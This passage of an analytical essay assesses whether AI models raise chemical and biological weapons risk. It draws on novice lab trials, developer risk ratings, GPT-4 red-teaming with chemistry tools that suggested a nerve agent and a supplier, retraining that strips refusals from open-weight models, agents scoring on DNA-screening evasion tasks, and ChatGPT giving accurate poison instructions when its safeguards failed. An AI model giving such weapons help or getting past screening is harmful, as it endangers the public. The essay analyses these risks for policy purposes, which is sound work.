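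A better explanation may be that errors do more damage in laboratory work. Going from 5% to 17% on a set of questions is a large improvement, even though most answers are still wrong. But a person assembling DNA has to get every choice right, and one wrong reagent can ruin the work that follows. Part of the gap may also be chance, because the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

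The other common explanation is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that Lentzos and colleagues had stressed in the Bulletin. Lim's argument depends on something like this. MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, expected a lack of tacit knowledge, equipment and materials to hinder AI-assisted biotechnology for most people. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to hold the equipment or what healthy cells look like.

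But Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor, and more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. They had much more trouble assembling DNA, where choosing the right sequences and reagents depends partly on information. So the results are consistent with Lim's prediction that a better search tool would not be enough, but they don't show that missing hand skills were the reason. If some failures came from wrong information, more accurate models could prevent them.

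Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the tacit-knowledge argument more generally. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and existing efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

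One determined person's success proves that the barrier can be overcome, but it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. Unlike a pathogen, an explosive doesn't have to be kept alive. Hong's trial is better evidence about biology because it also counted failures, but it made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

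### How developers rate their newest models

The models in Hong's trial are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. All the trials described here concern biology, and there seems to be no comparable published trial on chemical weapons. Results from growing living cells may not carry over to chemistry.

Developers have had to make decisions without this evidence. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI defined this level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the rating and the extra safeguards anyway. OpenAI explains in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it did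 not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough.

The rating is therefore a decision about safeguards and should not count as a measurement of uplift. The decision is defensible because people could die if the rating is too low, whereas a rating that is too high blocks some legitimate biologists' questions. OpenAI had pointed out in its 2024 study that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, although missing a real danger may be the worse mistake.

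Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treated its newest model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5, the configuration with fewer safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July it again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

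According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released two versions of the same model in September. Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has added safeguards that block certain biology tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not do this, using both automated tests and tests run by people. MCNAIR highlighted how much the assessment depended on the tests run by people. These are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

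Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 is consistent with Hong's results, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners using mid-2025 models, while Anthropic was worried about capable teams using a model released a year later. The same help can also matter much more to a capable team. In the invented example, raising the first chance from 0.5 to 0.9 added 0.4 percentage points to the total chance of success for an attacker with a 0.1 chance at each practical stage. For a team with a 0.5 chance at each of those stages, the same change would raise the total from 12.5% to 22.5%, a gain 25 times as large.

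## Whether tools, downloadable models and real users raise the danger

Ian Stewart and John Burden worried more about later systems than about the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had tested. Stewart expected problems from chatbots with internet access and from developers who skipped safeguards, while Burden feared a model that anyone could retrain. Some evidence now exists on each prediction, but nearly all of it concerns biology and much of it comes from the companies that built the models.

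### Chemistry with tools attached

Before Stewart warned of "live shopping lists for weapons", one of OpenAI's testers had built something similar for a harmless purpose. The tester connected GPT-4 to programs that could search scientific papers and the web, look up molecules, propose small changes to them and check whether a commercial catalogue sold the modified versions. GPT-4 chose a program, sent it a request and used the output to decide what to do next, repeating this until it had an answer.

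The tester started with a leukaemia drug and asked for compounds that act in a similar way but are altered enough to be unpatented, and for a supplier. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 found alternative chemicals for sale, and warned that someone could do the same starting from a dangerous compound.

The tester also tried to buy one of the suggested chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address rather than a home one, yet the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or had made a mistake. A single order by a university researcher is poor evidence of how suppliers would treat a stranger, particularly one who wanted something they restrict.

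Two weeks after Gaulkin's article, the Financial Times published a more alarming account. Andrew White, the chemist on the team, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. He had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. OpenAI did not name the tester in the leukaemia example, but the tools were so similar that it was probably also White.

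White's account seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The tools probably explain most of the difference. With them, GPT-4 did not have to invent a molecule, because another program could propose the changes. OpenAI made its statement in a section on weapons that is mainly about GPT-4 alone, and described the chemistry experiment separately.

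The two accounts may also use different standards. In the leukaemia example, "novel" meant only that nobody had patented the compound, which is a low standard. White said that GPT-4 had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, but neither he nor OpenAI reported that anyone had made it or checked that it was poisonous. If "engineer" means designing something that works, he had not shown that GPT-4 could do it. OpenAI should still have presented the two findings together, because anyone who read only the weapons section would have underestimated what GPT-4 could do with ordinary chemistry software.

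In 2023 these additions were unusual enough to worry the testers. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher on the red team, described GPT-4 to Murgia as "frozen" and asked what would happen if it had access to the internet. Since then browsing has become a standard feature, and companies sell agents, models that carry out a series of steps with tools and little supervision. OpenAI also trained its downloadable models to use a browser. This matters for weapons risks because browsing had substantially improved models' scores in OpenAI's earlier biological risk tests, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

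Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The models worked as agents, using programming tools to attempt ten DNA design problems of a kind that comes up in legitimate research. Eleven solved every problem in at least one of three attempts. The models did worse on a task that tested whether they could get a dangerous order past DNA suppliers' checks, where the best average score was 46%. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduced both tasks, recommends that developers restrict all models' ability to evade these checks.

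Stewart was right that tools would make chatbots more capable. But nobody ordered any DNA in these tests, and other language models graded the second task, so it is still unclear whether tools help an attacker obtain restricted materials. The only real purchase in this evidence is the ambiguous one from 2023.

### Models that anyone can download

Burden said "all bets are off" if GPT-4 leaked without its safety training, but companies now publish powerful models deliberately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists among the consequences that the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

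Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested a scenario close to Burden's before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They played an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it stayed about as capable as before. They then trained it further on biology problems and on using a browser.

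Burden was right about the loss of safeguards. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but a competent attacker can undo that training.

The extra biology training achieved less than his remark suggests. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four OpenAI biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biotechnology risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached "High".

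Burden had suggested that an attacker could retrain a leaked model on "more chemistry knowledge". This study provides little evidence on chemistry, because all of its weapons-related tests were about biology. It does hint that adding scientific text may not help much. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without that cut. But OpenAI only reduced this data, and a model that had never seen any of it might gain a lot from it.

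Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. The retrained version was generally the best open-weight model they tested, but only by small margins. They had not retrained its rivals, so they probably overstated its lead. A smaller lead supports OpenAI's decision to release the model, but the study did not measure how dangerous the rivals could become if they were retrained too.

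Another problem with judging each release against the models already available is that small increases add up. If ten companies in turn release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, each can truthfully say it added very little, although together they added 30 points. The method is reasonable for deciding whether one particular release matters, but it is a bad way to decide how capable open-weight models should be allowed to become.

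In Reflection AI's tests, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on SecureBio's test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. SecureBio says a score of 31% is already better than the median expert, even though the experts answered questions chosen to suit their own fields. A written test cannot establish that a model would help in a laboratory, as the earlier trials with novices showed. But in 2023 the testers found GPT-4's longer technical answers vague and unreliable, whereas anyone can now download a model that outscores most specialists on questions about laboratory problems.

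Reflection AI also provides the best evidence on what Stewart called his bigger concern, that other developers would not add OpenAI's safeguards. It gave 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should refuse under SecureBio's policy for general users. Three of the models, including OpenAI's and Reflection AI's own, refused between 61% and 77% of the requests, while the other ten each refused less than 36%. The three stricter models also answered nearly all of a separate set of harmless questions, so they were not refusing everything. Stewart's prediction has held up well, although the difference between the models matters less if an attacker can retrain any of them.

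Reflection AI then tested whether its model, Beam, would help novices more than Kimi K3, a leading rival, would. Twenty people without scientific or technical degrees had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus, using only the model assigned to them. An expert scored the plans. The ten people with Beam averaged 0.4 points and the ten with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 scored 56.

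The company concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The zeros support this for most people, since a model can't have helped much if its user still scored nothing. But the trial had no group without a model, so nobody knows how the person who scored 56 would have done alone. That person matters because very few people want to build a biological weapon, and the danger comes from the rare one who is unusually capable. The participants also used a pre-launch version of Beam that could still refuse their requests, whereas an attacker could remove its refusals.

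Meta, whose leaked model had prompted Gaulkin's question, has also assessed a model it planned to release openly. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tested the model's scientific knowledge and ability to design experiments, and judged that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe. The assessment focused on biological agents. Reflection AI likewise rated Beam's added risk as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models.

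"All bets are off" was therefore too strong, because removing a model's safeguards does not give it abilities it lacks. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial worked without the usual safety classifiers, and few finished. But Burden's worry has become more serious as downloadable models have improved. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence of safety, but it comes mostly from models weaker than those now available, which will stay available for good.

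### What people have asked ChatGPT

OpenAI's testers in 2023 did not try to estimate how many people would use GPT-4 to seek such weapons. The Wall Street Journal partly answered that question in July 2026, when it reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) notes that the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI.

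Summaries of the Journal's report differ on when users made the requests. Pearl says they came in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they have come since that summer. The longer period is more likely, because Mediafax's *WSJ* mentions disturbing exchanges from early 2026. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, but the summaries don't give an exact share.

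Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". According to Herald Business, some answers were simple enough for a person with high-school biology to follow. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, so its safeguards failed in these cases.

This is a clear change from 2023, but an accurate answer alone does not give someone a weapon. The summaries describe requests and replies, and do not report that any of these people obtained materials, tried to make anything or attacked anyone. Mediafax adds that similar requests went to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots.

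The "hundreds" of users are best read as a count of the people OpenAI noticed, and don't measure how common dangerous intent is. Some of them were probably curious or writing fiction, while people with worse intentions may have escaped detection.

A large share of the questions were about poisons, which makes the report less worrying in one way, because a poisoner is likely to kill far fewer people than a pandemic would. But the practical obstacles that Yong-Bee Lim stressed may be smaller for some poisons than for living pathogens, so an accurate answer about a poison could matter more.

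Pearl was not very alarmed. He observed that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given violent people so far has been general advice and encouragement. In one case, members of the armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. Pearl thought a good book would probably have helped them just as much. Lauren Kahn held a similar view of GPT-4 in 2023.

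OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the police, which no US law required it to do. The company told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It also said that its safety measures had become significantly stronger.

Reporting only credible threats is sensible, because the police could not usefully investigate every student who asks about a toxin. OpenAI's use of this rule is harder to defend. Mediafax reports that one user who received detailed instructions for a poison also mentioned killing their parents, and that OpenAI banned the account without alerting the authorities. A ban does little to stop someone who already has the answer and can open another account or download a model.

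The bans do show one advantage of a model that runs on a company's own computers. OpenAI could find these conversations, have experts read them and close the accounts. If the same people had used an open-weight model at home, nobody would have known they had asked.

### Who checks the companies

OpenAI chose who tested GPT-4 and what to publish, which is why Burden worried about pressure to hide bad results. Since then, two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have also tested the company's models.

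According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had been evaluating the abilities of the company's models in fields including chemistry and biology for more than a year. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI let UK AISI's staff use versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, see prototypes of the safeguards and read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also turned off account bans so that the testers could continue.

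UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says it fixed some by changing its products and others by retraining its monitoring systems or correcting how it enforced its policies. It says the two teams then repeated the process. CAISI separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

These testers had much deeper access than most of the 2022–23 testers seem to have had, and they worked for governments rather than OpenAI. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. An attack that worked against the whole system now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and ban them.

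The Journal's report fits this assessment. OpenAI noticed the users and banned them, but some had already received detailed answers. Good monitoring limits how long a person can misuse ChatGPT, but it cannot undo the answers that person has already received.

The Journal's report is more troubling on Burden's worry, which was about what happens inside a company. As The Decoder summarises it, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Outsiders can't judge these decisions without seeing the evidence. Better evidence can justify a lower rating, and excessive refusals do obstruct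 legitimate science, but a company under commercial pressure would give the same reasons.

Government testing addresses only part of Burden's concern. OpenAI will find it harder to overlook a weakness that someone outside the company knows about. But the agreements are voluntary, and OpenAI wrote the description of the work, which contains no results from CAISI's chemical and biological evaluations. The company could still leave an embarrassing result out of its public account. An institute with a right to test the models and publish its findings would guard against that much better.

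Developers of open-weight models face the same temptation when they assess their own releases, and government testing of these models has been narrower. In July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open release, but it covered only cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) reported that the model was significantly weaker at these than the most recent leading systems. We can't reliably infer from this how capable the model is in biology, where it had the highest score of the 13 open-weight models on two of Reflection AI's four written knowledge tests.
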